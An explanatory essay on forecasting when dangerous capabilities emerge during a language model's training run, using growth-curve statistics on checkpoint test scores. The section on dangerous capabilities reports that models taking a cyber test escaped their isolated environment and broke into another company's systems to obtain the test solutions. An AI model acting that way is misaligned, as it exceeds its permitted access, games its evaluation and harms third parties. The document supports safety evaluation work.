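# Modelling the growth of dangerous capabilities within a single training run

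## What happens in a training run and what the forecast must say

A large language model is a program that predicts text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training is the long automatic process that sets them. At any point during training, the developer can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model that the developer can test and score. The scores for one skill across successive checkpoints form a trajectory.

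Some of the skills that grow during training could do serious harm, and developers want to know about them before they appear. Psychologists use latent growth curve models to describe similar data, the repeated test scores of growing children. Applied to checkpoints, such a model should separate the growth that many skills share from the growth specific to one dangerous skill, and forecast when that skill will reach a level that calls for action.

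### The stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next token in a passage. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss, which measures the model's error, is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct one. If *p* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss on that token falls from 1.39 to 0.69. Whatever a model learns about hacking or virology in pretraining is a by-product of predicting text.

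Few leading companies publish their full training recipes, so the clearest accounts come from open projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its data and code along with its models. The team first trained the larger model, which has 32 billion weights, on 5.5 trillion tokens of general text. In a later pretraining stage, usually called midtraining, they trained it on 100 billion tokens, less than 2% of the earlier amount, selected to improve its skill in code, mathematics and answering questions. A short stage on long documents followed.

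After that, the model learns to imitate worked examples, and then trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. The model attempts a problem, a checking program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole run took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, with 47 days for everything up to the long documents and nine for the rest. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same sequence for a newer model, with 7.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and roughly 100 billion of midtraining. The Instella team released one checkpoint for each stage, while the Olmo team released every intermediate one, which provides far more data for a growth model.

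Scores don't always rise from one stage to the next. On an instruction-following test, the smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model scored 77.9 after imitation, 75.9 after the paired answers and 88.2 after RL. On a 2024 mathematics competition, it scored 69.6, 74.6 and 71.6 after the same three stages. A training run can also split into branches. Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel and merged the results into one checkpoint. Training can continue after a model is released, too. After the first release, they extended the RL stage from 750 steps to 2,300, and performance had still not fully levelled off.

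### Dangerous capabilities and thresholds

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that scores from different models or checkpoints are comparable. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says a capability becomes dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm. By this definition, a high benchmark score alone does not make a capability dangerous.

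Breaking into computer networks is the clearest example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had exploited an unknown vulnerability, left their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained solutions to the test. CSIS also cites a timeline in which models still in training coordinated exploits weeks earlier. If that timeline is right, testing a model only after training is too late for some skills.

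One biological example is helping a novice recover a live virus from its genetic material. In one study that CSIS describes, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as people with only the internet. But a trial with 153 participants found that mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage laboratory work.

Many developers have therefore named levels of capability at which they will add safeguards or stop. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls these capability thresholds a core part of its members' safety frameworks. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy known kinds of biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic says "it is difficult to say with full confidence" whether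 its Claude Mythos 5.1 model passes this threshold. The company generally tests several snapshots of a model during training and considers the trend across them along with the release candidate's results.

A statistical model cannot directly forecast when a capability will cross a threshold defined only in words. Someone first has to decide which score on which test will represent the threshold. That decision is uncertain because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, nobody can yet reliably predict what a given benchmark gain means for real-world capability. The forecast is uncertain for the same reason, however good its statistics are.

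### The forecasting question

Suppose that a developer plans to train a model on 12 trillion tokens and has a test of 200 hazardous-skill tasks. (The numbers are invented.) The checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens solve 10%, 16% and 25% of the tasks. The developer has set the threshold at 50%, and the next test is due at 8 trillion. Call the crossing time *T*: the point in training at which the skill first reaches its threshold. The forecast then consists of two probabilities:

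- P(*T* ≤ 8 trillion, given 10%, 16%, 25% and no crossing so far)
- P(*T* ≤ 12 trillion, given the same)

The chance of a crossing before the next test helps determine whether to test sooner. The chance of a crossing before the run ends, which is at least as high, helps determine whether to start building safeguards now.

Between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, the score rose 4.5 points per trillion. A straight line at that rate reaches 50% at about 9.6 trillion, after the next test but before the run ends at 12 trillion. Even a moderate slowdown would keep the score below 50% for the whole run, while faster growth could bring it to 50% before the next test. The forecast therefore has to give the two probabilities rather than a single date, and they must account for both this uncertainty about growth and the noise in a 200-item test.

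The definition of the event also must not depend on later data. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) at first counted a skill as present when its score reached half of the run's maximum. An outlier late in one run shifted the maximum and silently broke the rule, so Howe switched to absolute levels. In the later experiments on small language models, a skill had to hold its level for two tests in a row.

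A forecast also needs enough lead time, which is the amount of training between a warning and the event. The Frontier Model Forum reports that thorough assessment of a model near a threshold takes a few days to a couple of weeks. On Olmo 3's 56-day schedule, two weeks is a quarter of the run. An accurate forecast may still be useless if it warns only a day ahead.

Two similar problems have been studied more. One is forecasting across successive model releases. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits growth curves to the best benchmark score any model had reached at each date from 2020 to 2025. Each new high can come from a different model, and unlike a checkpoint's score, this running record can never fall. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) also follows danger over time, but it uses a theoretical model of how well testing gives early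 warning and has no checkpoint data.

The other approach is to forecast across model sizes, from small finished models to a large one. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) does this with hundreds of models and twelve benchmarks, and finds that different skills benefit from different ways of using computing power. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) and *AI Cartography* (2026) also estimate hidden abilities from benchmark scores, with model size as a predictor. These methods are closely related to growth models, but use size in place of time. A developer can use them to estimate roughly what to expect of a 32-billion-weight model, but not to tell whether a given run, a third of the way through, is ahead of or behind that expectation.

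### Growth models, from children to checkpoints

A girl scores 20 on a reading test at age seven, 27 at eight, 31 at nine and 38 at ten. A straight line that starts at about 20 and rises about 6 points a year describes her progress fairly well, missing only noise, or a good or bad year. A classmate might start at 30 and gain 3 a year. A latent growth curve model describes a whole sample of children in this way. As Preacher explains in *Latent Growth Curve Models*, it estimates the average starting level and rate, how much each varies between children, and how the two are related (whether children who start lower tend to catch up, for instance). A child's true starting level and rate are called "latent" because nobody observes them; the model infers them from the scores. Such quantities are called growth factors.

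JMP's *Example of a Latent Growth Curve Model* (2025), a manual for statistical software, illustrates the method with a typical application, students' achievement scores over four years. The method is useful for forecasting because it draws on data from the whole group. If a new pupil has only two scores, a straight line through them would be a poor guide to the fourth year, but the spread of growth rates among hundreds of earlier pupils shows which later scores are likely and which would be very unusual.

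The same model applies if a checkpoint's score replaces the child's and training tokens replace age. The substitution is statistically legitimate. Preacher notes that the horizontal axis need not be time and gives dosage as one alternative, and tokens are a kind of dose. The scarcity of data is a harder problem. Preacher describes these models as most useful with large samples and usually at least four or five measurements per case, meaning per unit whose trajectory is modelled. Three measurements are the minimum for testing whether growth is linear, and six test it far better. The invented run provides three measurements of a single case.

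The same forecasting model can also cover several skills, each with its own curve, and include shared growth, the part of a skill's growth that it has in common with others. Anthropic wrote that it had not specifically trained Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks, and that any skill the model has there probably reflects general gains in capability. If so, progress in ordinary programming should help to forecast progress in hacking. But if a dangerous skill rises sharply on its own, ordinary benchmarks will not show it.

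The method is several decades old. William Meredith and John Tisak set out latent curve analysis in general form in 1990, building on statistical work from the 1950s. From the 1980s on, John McArdle developed growth curves within structural equation modelling, the framework psychologists already used for relations among unobserved quantities. In 1999 Bengt Muthén and Kerby Shedden extended the method to the growth mixture model, which allows for hidden classes of people, each with its own typical curve. They applied it to heavy drinking among young adults.

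*Extending Mixture of Experts Model to Investigate Heterogeneity of Trajectories* (2020) uses a mixture model to sort pupils' mathematics scores into three classes, with about 17%, 45% and 38% of the pupils. In *Predictions of Individual Change*, Sterba and Bauer (2014) contrast such classes with growth that varies continuously from person to person, and use a "late-onset" class as one illustration. A skill that stays flat for most of a training run and then rises sharply would belong in a class like that.

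### What researchers have and have not tried

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a study that fits a latent growth curve model or a growth mixture model to dangerous-capability scores across a frontier model's checkpoints. The evidence on whether this would work comes from studies of harmless skills and small models, and from statistical work on human development.

There is a fair amount of research on how harmless skills develop during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks the order in which skills emerge in nine open models, using about 20 checkpoints from each. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to benchmark scores against the logarithm of tokens, and uses them to estimate where each score starts to rise and how steeply. This is close to growth-curve modelling, but the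 study fits each curve separately, so it doesn't estimate how trajectories vary across a population. A forecast from three early scores would need that estimate.

*A Quantitative Experimental Repeated Measures Study of Training Dynamics* (2026) measures variation between repeated runs by training one small model from several seeds, the random starting points that make otherwise identical runs differ. The spread of loss between seeds roughly doubled over training, from 0.0167 to 0.0355, though all the runs followed the same broad path. This is the closest statistical study to modelling capability growth within a run, but it measures loss rather than any skill.

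The mixture idea also has forerunners in two papers that describe finished runs. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) groups a small model's learning curves for points of grammar into ten clusters, which only partly match linguists' categories. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) divides training into hidden phases and compares the paths that runs with different random seeds take through them.

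Actual forecasts are rarer. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on the records of open training runs and predicts scores on 66 ordinary tasks with an average error of about 2%. Howe trained 30 tiny models that differed only in their seed, and used an internal structure that forms earlier to forecast when each would learn to continue a repeated sequence. The typical warning came 975 steps ahead, about 15% of training. This is the best evidence so far that timing within a single run is predictable at all, but the skill is simple and its precursor was already known. Nobody has identified a comparable precursor for the ability to write a viral-recovery protocol.

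*Developmental Cognitive Interpretability*, a 2026 research agenda, also aims to model how hidden traits change over training. Its worked example covers the goals of maze-running agents, not their capabilities, and the approach has not yet been extended to language models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes nearly all the evidence for early warning from internal signals as retrospective. Researchers identify the precursor after training is over, then find it in the saved checkpoints. The survey calls forecasting in advance "underdeveloped" for the transitions that matter to safety. Developers who test several snapshots of each new model already have some of the scores needed to fit a growth model, but none has published one.

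## Choosing the cases: tasks, repeated runs or smaller models

A growth model uses differences between cases. In a study of schoolchildren, the obvious choice is to treat each child as a case. The developer in the invented example could treat each of its 200 tasks as a case, or train more models and treat each run as a case. This choice determines what kind of variation the model estimates, and therefore which questions the developer can answer with the forecast.

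### Why one run is not enough

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the score of run *i* after *t* trillion tokens follows a straight line:

score = *aᵢ* + *bᵢt* + noise

Each run has its own slope *bᵢ*. Across all the runs that one training recipe could produce, the slopes have an average β and a standard deviation τ. Testing more checkpoints of a single run averages out the noise until the developer knows that run's slope almost exactly, but the developer still knows nothing about τ. A slope of 4.5 points per trillion tokens could occur whether every run of the recipe grows at 4.5 or runs average 3 and vary widely. The usual formula for a variance can't be used with one run, because it divides by the number of runs minus one, which is zero.

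Even a developer that wants a forecast for this run only needs to know how much slopes vary between runs, because early in training it doesn't know this run's slope well. The invented run's slope of 4.5 comes from two scores, and if the 200 tasks behave like a fresh random sample each time, it has a standard error of about 2. The best estimate then mixes the run's own slope with the average of similar runs, and the run's own slope gets the weight τ²/(τ² + 2²), where τ is the standard deviation of slopes across similar runs. Say that similar runs average 3 points per trillion tokens. If τ is 0.5, the weight is only 0.06, the estimate is 3.1, and the line reaches the 50% threshold at about 12.1 trillion tokens, just after the run ends. If τ is 2, the weight is one half, the estimate is 3.75, and the line reaches 50% at about 10.7 trillion, before the run ends. So whether the skill is forecast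 to cross its threshold during the run depends on τ, which the developer can only estimate from other runs.

Estimating τ requires at least two runs, and two give only a very imprecise estimate. If slopes are normally distributed, a 95% interval from two runs extends from about half the observed spread to 32 times it. With ten runs, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the observed spread.

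In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) distinguished the artifact, one particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. Most published results concerned a few artifacts, but people read them as results about procedures. The team therefore trained BERT, an early Google language model, 25 times from different seeds. They also devised a method that randomly resamples both the seeds and the test items, so its error bars include the variation from both.

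### What holds between models may not hold within one

Using data from other runs to model a single run raises an old dispute in psychology over whether a pattern found by comparing people also describes what happens within any one person. Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, argues that in general it does not.

The argument starts from the psychologist Raymond Cattell's "data box", a cube of scores whose three axes are persons, variables and occasions. One kind of slice holds the scores of many people on a single occasion, and another holds the scores of one person on many occasions. When the box is applied to training, runs replace persons, skills replace variables and checkpoints replace occasions. A leaderboard of finished models is then a slice of the first kind, and the scores from one run's checkpoints are a slice of the second.

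Two such slices of a normally distributed process must have the same statistical structure if the process is both stationary and homogeneous. Stationary means that its mean and dependencies do not change over time, and homogeneous means that every individual follows the same dynamic model. A process that meets both conditions is ergodic. Learning almost never is, because rising scores do not have a constant mean.

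Hamaker and Schuurman (2025), in *Ergodicity in psychology*, give an invented example in which the correlation between people has the opposite sign to the correlation within each person. Everyone feels less anxious after a drink, but people who drink more are more anxious. Real data can show a similar difference. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* reports an analysis of six samples in which fear and avoidance always went together when researchers compared people. When researchers followed individuals over time, some showed no such link, and a few showed the reverse.

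The differences between finished language models are strongly structured. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a factor analysis in which one general ability contributes to every benchmark, and model size explains about a quarter of the variation in that ability. Bigger models tend to be better at most things, so scores in programming and hacking probably correlate across models. But a spurt in programming halfway through a training run doesn't necessarily bring a spurt in hacking.

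Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on this from single runs. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, they tested Olmo 3 checkpoints on problems where a shallow pattern leads to one answer and real understanding to another, and checked whether checkpoints that did well on one dataset also did well on related ones. The correlations were usually low, though higher in the larger model. Their tests are designed to expose this kind of instability, and scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed steady, so scores on a conventional hazard test may be more stable. A strong correlation, however, doesn't show that two skills are related, because any two skills that both rise during a run will correlate strongly across its checkpoints.

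Molenaar applies the criticism to latent growth curve models because they pool across individuals. I think the criticism holds for only one of the two conditions.

A growth model describes a changing average explicitly, so it can handle rising scores. But it requires a form of homogeneity, in which every case follows the same kind of curve and differs only in growth factors drawn from one distribution. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* discusses a partial remedy, "conditional ergodicity", in which the two structures may agree once the analyst controls for whatever affects them differently. For training runs, the obvious things to control for are model size, the data mixture and the schedule for the size of weight adjustments. A developer can do this more easily than a psychologist, because it knows all three exactly and can hold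 them fixed.

### Four ways to lay out the data

| What counts as a case | What the layout can estimate | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Each task in one run | How growth varies from task to task | How far the whole run is from typical |
| Each run of one recipe, with different seeds | How growth varies between repeated runs | The effect of a larger size or a new recipe |
| Each smaller model's run | How growth changes with size | Growth in skills that small models lack |
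| Nothing: one run is a time series | How skills move together in this run | Variation between runs |

Using **tasks as cases** takes the fewest extra resources, since the developer already has 200 tasks. If the model attempts each one many times at every checkpoint, the developer can track each task's success rate over the training run. This layout assumes that the hazardous tasks and any ordinary tasks in the analysis come from one population. That assumption fails if, say, the developer has removed virology texts from the training data, so that success on virology tasks no longer grows as it does on other biology tasks.

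Adding tasks also cannot show whether an effect is specific to one training run. Suppose a change in the training schedule raises every score by three points. All 200 trajectories include the increase, so fitting a growth model to them cannot show whether it would occur in other runs. More tasks would narrow the model's error bars without reducing that uncertainty.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* shows that a model's scores on some tasks can be used to estimate its scores on others. The researchers held out composite tasks one at a time, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. They predicted each task's trajectory from tasks that the model represents similarly inside its network, and on average explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. Each prediction used the other tasks' scores at the same checkpoint, so the method is useful for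 estimating a skill that nobody has tested, but it does not forecast later scores. The researchers also dropped tasks whose scores hardly moved, mostly ones that involved reversing a word and stayed at zero. A hazardous skill that appears late would have similarly flat scores for most of the run.

Repeated runs of one recipe with different random seeds are the closest equivalent to a sample of children, and τ can be estimated directly from them. This approach assumes that the current run is another draw from the same recipe. Results from small models are somewhat encouraging. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, Lakretz and King, 2023) found that 48 small models learned language skills in a broadly similar order. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) tracked predictions of a million individual tokens through five runs. A token's learning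 curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were.

The assumption of a normal distribution is less well supported. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, took a model with half a billion weights, randomised its final layers 80 times and trained each copy further on text that included 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies stayed near 0% because they never learned the answer format, while the others reached the 25% expected from guessing or did better. An average slope would describe neither group. A model three times larger showed no such split when trained on the same mixture.

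Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found something similar in full training runs. Some of the smallest models never learned to repeat a sequence, while all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did, at different times. The split seems to occur where a model is barely large enough for the skill. Frontier models are very large, but they may be barely large enough for the most dangerous skills, so their size alone doesn't rule out a similar split. Averaging over tasks helps a little, because Baherwani and colleagues also found that models learned different examples of one skill at different times. A 200-task score can therefore rise smoothly even if performance on each task jumps.

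Repeating a frontier run ten times would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option is to continue training from one checkpoint several times, with a different data order each time. These branches share a history, so they show only the variation that arises after the checkpoint, but that is much of the variation that matters for a forecast made at that point.

**Smaller models as cases.** Here size enters as a predictor of growth:

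*bᵢ* = γ₀ + γ₁ ln(sizeᵢ) + deviation

Forecasting from small models requires assuming that the current run belongs to the same family, at a size outside their range. A small model that scores zero on viral-recovery tasks throughout its run contributes nothing to the slope. The shape of the curve can also change with size. On one letter-counting test, Wen and colleagues saw the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 stay near zero throughout pretraining, while the 32-billion-parameter model often solved such problems and then lost the ability.

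**One run as a time series.** Molenaar favours analysing an individual as a time series, in particular with dynamic factor analysis, which uses that individual's series to infer how a few unobserved quantities drive many measured ones. Applied to a training run, the method needs no other runs, but it assumes that the run's future follows the same rules as its past, or that the analyst has modelled how the rules change. A switch from pretraining to midtraining or RL can break that assumption.

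It also needs many checkpoints. If each of four skills depends on the previous values of all four, there are 16 coefficients to estimate, but three checkpoints give only two transitions, or eight numbers to fit. Scores can also swing sharply between nearby checkpoints. In one test by Wen and colleagues, the answers to the worked examples run 1, 2, 3, and the language model has to do the next sum instead of answering 4. The larger Olmo 3 scored 81% at 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% at 2.19 trillion and 82% at 2.21 trillion. A developer who had tested only the middle checkpoint would have concluded that the skill was absent. One further training step barely changed the answers, and merging five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them.

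In practice, a developer can combine these layouts. It could train a small model with several seeds to estimate τ, add a few larger models to estimate the effect of size, and test every run on the same 200 tasks. This assumes that the spread between large runs is similar to the spread between small ones.

### What fifty small runs show

The best public evidence on that spread comes from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extended Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, to 50 training runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Every run used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text. The seed changed both the starting weights and how the text was shuffled into batches. Each run has 154 checkpoints, closely spaced over the first 1,000 steps and then one every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1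 billion tokens, up to step 143,000.

Benchmark accuracy followed much the same path from seed to seed. The team found two exceptions, defined as runs whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights and sudden spikes in the training loss. Agreement on individual questions was weaker, settling at about 0.5 between two seeds of the same size, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Runs with nearly equal scores often gave different answers, which suggests that a whole test's trajectory carries over to a new run better than a single task's.

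This supports borrowing the average curve and the ordinary spread from repeated runs of the same recipe, but it is poor evidence about unusual runs. Two outliers in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Both outliers did badly, so in a hazard test they would have crossed the threshold late or not at all. Developers worry more about unusually fast runs, and ten runs per size would probably not include a kind that occurs once in fifty.

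Van der Wal and colleagues also tried to predict the final performance of the 410-million-weight runs from statistics of their weights, which they used to sort each run into phases. The predictions worked well with complete runs, even when the phases had been defined on smaller models. With partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps. In the invented run, that fraction is about 10 trillion tokens, well past the next test at 8 trillion. Much of the success came from recognising the two failed runs. At 160 million weights, where no run failed, the statistics explained only 3% of the variation in final scores.

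The small size of these models limits what their runs can show. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 is nearly 80 times larger than the largest of them. On the harder benchmarks, every size scored no better than chance, so the runs contain no growth in difficult skills. Accuracy also fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at every size except the largest, and a growth model might wrongly predict the same late drop in a bigger run. The runs stop at the end of pretraining, so they provide no evidence on how midtraining or RL changes the spread.

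### Public checkpoint collections

Anyone who wants to try these layouts without training models can use released checkpoints.

| Collection | Weights | Runs | Checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million | 10 per size | 154 per run, mostly 2.1 billion tokens apart |
| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | 1 per size | The same spacing |
| Mistral project's GPT-2 models | 124 and 355 million | 10 in all | 600 per run |
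| MultiBERTs | One size | 25 | 28 for each of five runs |
| Olmo 2 | 1, 7 and 13 billion | 1 per size | From 5 billion tokens on, through midtraining |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | 1 per size | All intermediate ones, 20 billion tokens apart or closer |
| LLM360 (Amber and Crystal) | 7 billion | 1 each | About 20 or more in the first trillion tokens |
| Apertus | 8 and 70 billion | 1 per size | All intermediate ones |

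The Olmo models are the most useful for following a run across training stages. *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026) reports that the Allen Institute saves a checkpoint at least every 1,000 steps, and counts 267 published for one model. For the 7-billion-weight Olmo 2, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used 25 checkpoints from pretraining, which ended at 3,896 billion tokens, and 12 from the 50 billion tokens of midtraining that followed. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) could not locate the point where Olmo 3 begins to learn word forms, because the release has no checkpoints from that early in training.

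None of these collections has both large models and repeated runs. Van der Wal and colleagues mention one that comes closer, in which another team trained ten models, each with 7 billion weights, from different seeds on 210 billion tokens. The analysis covered 21 checkpoints, but the team has not released them.

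## Measuring a dangerous capability at each checkpoint

Every point on a trajectory is a test score, whether the case is a task, a run or a smaller model, and the score can differ from the model's real skill because of random error or bias. Repeating the measurement helps with random error, which moves the score up or down by chance, but not with bias, which moves it the same way every time. A growth model can also allow for random error once the developer knows its size. Bias is the worse problem for a forecast, because a bias that changes during training can look like growth or hide it.

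### The size of the random error

In the invented run, the checkpoints at 1, 2 and 4 trillion tokens solve 20, 32 and 50 of the 200 hazardous tasks. The growth model will convert the fraction solved, *p*, to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which have no upper or lower limit. On this scale the 50% threshold is 0.

If tasks succeed or fail independently, a success rate *p* on *n* tasks has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A small change in *p* changes the log-odds by 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

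standard error of the log-odds = 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*))

For the first checkpoint, *np*(1 − *p*) is 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18, and 1/√18 is about 0.24.

| Tokens | Tasks solved | Score | Error in points | Log-odds | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 | 10% | 2.1 | −2.20 | 0.24 |
| 2 trillion | 32 | 16% | 2.6 | −1.66 | 0.19 |
| 4 trillion | 50 | 25% | 3.1 | −1.10 | 0.16 |

The error grows in percentage points but shrinks in log-odds, so a model fitted to log-odds should give the earliest score the least weight.

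These errors combine the luck of the draw (another 200 tasks of the same kind might have been easier) with chance in the answers. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the total accordingly:

total variance = variance from the draw of tasks + variance from the answers

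If the third checkpoint always solves the same 50 tasks and always fails the other 150, the whole error comes from the draw of tasks, and extra attempts don't reduce it. If instead it has a one-in-four chance of solving each task, the whole error comes from the answers, and ten attempts at each task cut it from 0.16 to 0.05. Real models fall between these two cases. When Wang compared pairs of finished models on 500 mathematics problems, the error from the draw was typically less than half the error from the answers. For two training runs that started from one checkpoint, tested on 500 programming problems, the error from the draw was about a sixth of the error from the answers. Repeating attempts is therefore often an easy way to reduce the total error.

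If every checkpoint is tested on the same 200 tasks, a set that happens to be hard lowers all three scores together. The trajectory therefore looks smoother than its error bars suggest, though its level may still be wrong. Reusing the tasks does make the estimate of the slope more precise. Between 2 and 4 trillion tokens, the score rises 9 points. With fresh tasks each time, that rise would have a standard error of 4.0 points. With the same tasks, the standard error depends on how many results changed. It is 3.2 points if 30 tasks went from failure to success and 12 went the other way, and 2.0 points if 18 went from failure to success and none went the other way.

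Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, used the ten unreleased 7-billion-weight runs to make some of the first systematic measurements of how benchmark scores vary. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the runs' scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, although the usual 95% interval for a single run was about 4 points either way. All ten runs were tested on the same problems, so the spread between their scores didn't include the error that comes from which problems were drawn.

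The formula also assumes that task results are independent once the model's skill is accounted for. *AI Cartography* tested this assumption on more than 4,000 models and found leftover correlations between benchmark questions under every structure it tried. Hazardous tasks that share a target program or a virus are likely to be correlated too. If the 200 tasks came in 20 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same group, they would be only as informative as about 71 independent tasks, and the third checkpoint's error would rise from 0.16 to 0.27.

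### Fluctuation from one checkpoint to the next

A weight adjustment that helps with one batch of text can briefly hurt many skills, so scores fluctuate around their trend, and scores on similar tasks tend to fluctuate together. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this fluctuation over the last 30 checkpoints of several open models. For models with a billion weights, scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points. For a 32-billion-weight model, the standard deviation was 0.3% of the average score on a test of everyday common sense, 1.4% on ARC-Challenge, 3.7% on HumanEval and 8.9% on 500 hard mathematics problems.

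Adding more tasks doesn't eliminate this fluctuation. AutoBencher, a benchmark with over 30,000 questions, fluctuated more than the five other benchmarks in the comparison. If its questions flipped between right and wrong independently, the relative standard deviation of its score could not exceed about 1% at any accuracy above 25%. For the two largest models it was 1.3% and 1.4%, so many questions must have changed together. A random 300 questions from an easier science test gave a steadier score than all of AutoBencher. In general, Heineman and colleagues found that extra questions stopped helping much after the first thousand or two.

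The pattern is different across kinds of task, where fluctuations partly cancel out in the average. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, followed a 13-billion-weight model on nine categories, from translation to mathematical reasoning. Over the last fifth of the run, eight categories visibly fluctuated, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2.9 points. The overall average had a standard deviation of only 0.6, about what we would expect if the categories fluctuated independently. A hazard test is deliberately narrow, so it gets little of this benefit. A developer can't count on model size to help either, since the study compared seven models, from 150 million weights up, and the larger ones' scores were no steadier.

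If the whole hazard test fluctuates by 0.10 in log-odds, or about 1.9 points at a score of 25%, the third checkpoint's error becomes √(0.16² + 0.10²), or about 0.19. The 0.10 is invented, but it is similar to the total fluctuation of programming tests on open models with 7 billion weights. Ten times as many tasks would reduce the error to 0.11, but no number of tasks would reduce it below 0.10.

| Source of error | More tasks | More attempts per task | Several neighbouring checkpoints |
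|---|---|---|---|
| Draw of tasks | Reduces it | No effect | No effect |
| Chance in the answers | Reduces it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Fluctuation of the whole test | No effect | No effect | Reduces it |

The developer should therefore save a small cluster of checkpoints around each planned test. If five neighbouring checkpoints fluctuate independently, averaging their scores cuts the 0.10 to about 0.045. The cluster also shows how large the fluctuation is, but only roughly with five checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues needed about 20 to estimate it within 20% on most tests. They also found that tests whose scores fluctuate a lot between checkpoints differ a lot between seeds, so even a developer with a single run can use the fluctuation to choose a steady test.

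Instead of averaging scores, a developer can merge recent checkpoints by averaging their weights, then test the resulting model once. In *MaP*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) combined merging with a more lenient score, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. They measured how consistently later checkpoints scored higher than earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means always. The average across three models rose from about 0.64 to about 0.80. However, a threshold set for single attempts would no longer apply, because a model that succeeds on each attempt 10% of the time has an 81% chance of succeeding at least once in 16. The lenient score may still be more realistic for software exploits, where an attacker can try repeatedly and see what works.

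### Why an unfinished model scores too low

A checkpoint from the middle of a run usually scores lower than it would if the developer stopped the run there and finished the model properly. One reason is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. A high rate makes learning fast but keeps the weights overshooting good values. Developers lower the rate towards zero near the end of the run, and scores jump.

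*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a family of open Japanese models, shows the effect at several points in a single run. The team split off three branches from an 8-billion-parameter model and lowered the learning rate in each, ending them at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. Scores rose rapidly in every branch once the rate began to fall. They rose sharply again when the team lowered the rate in the main run after about 10 trillion tokens, most of all in multistep reasoning and school mathematics. A growth model fitted only to main-run checkpoints from before the rate fell would not have predicted that rise.

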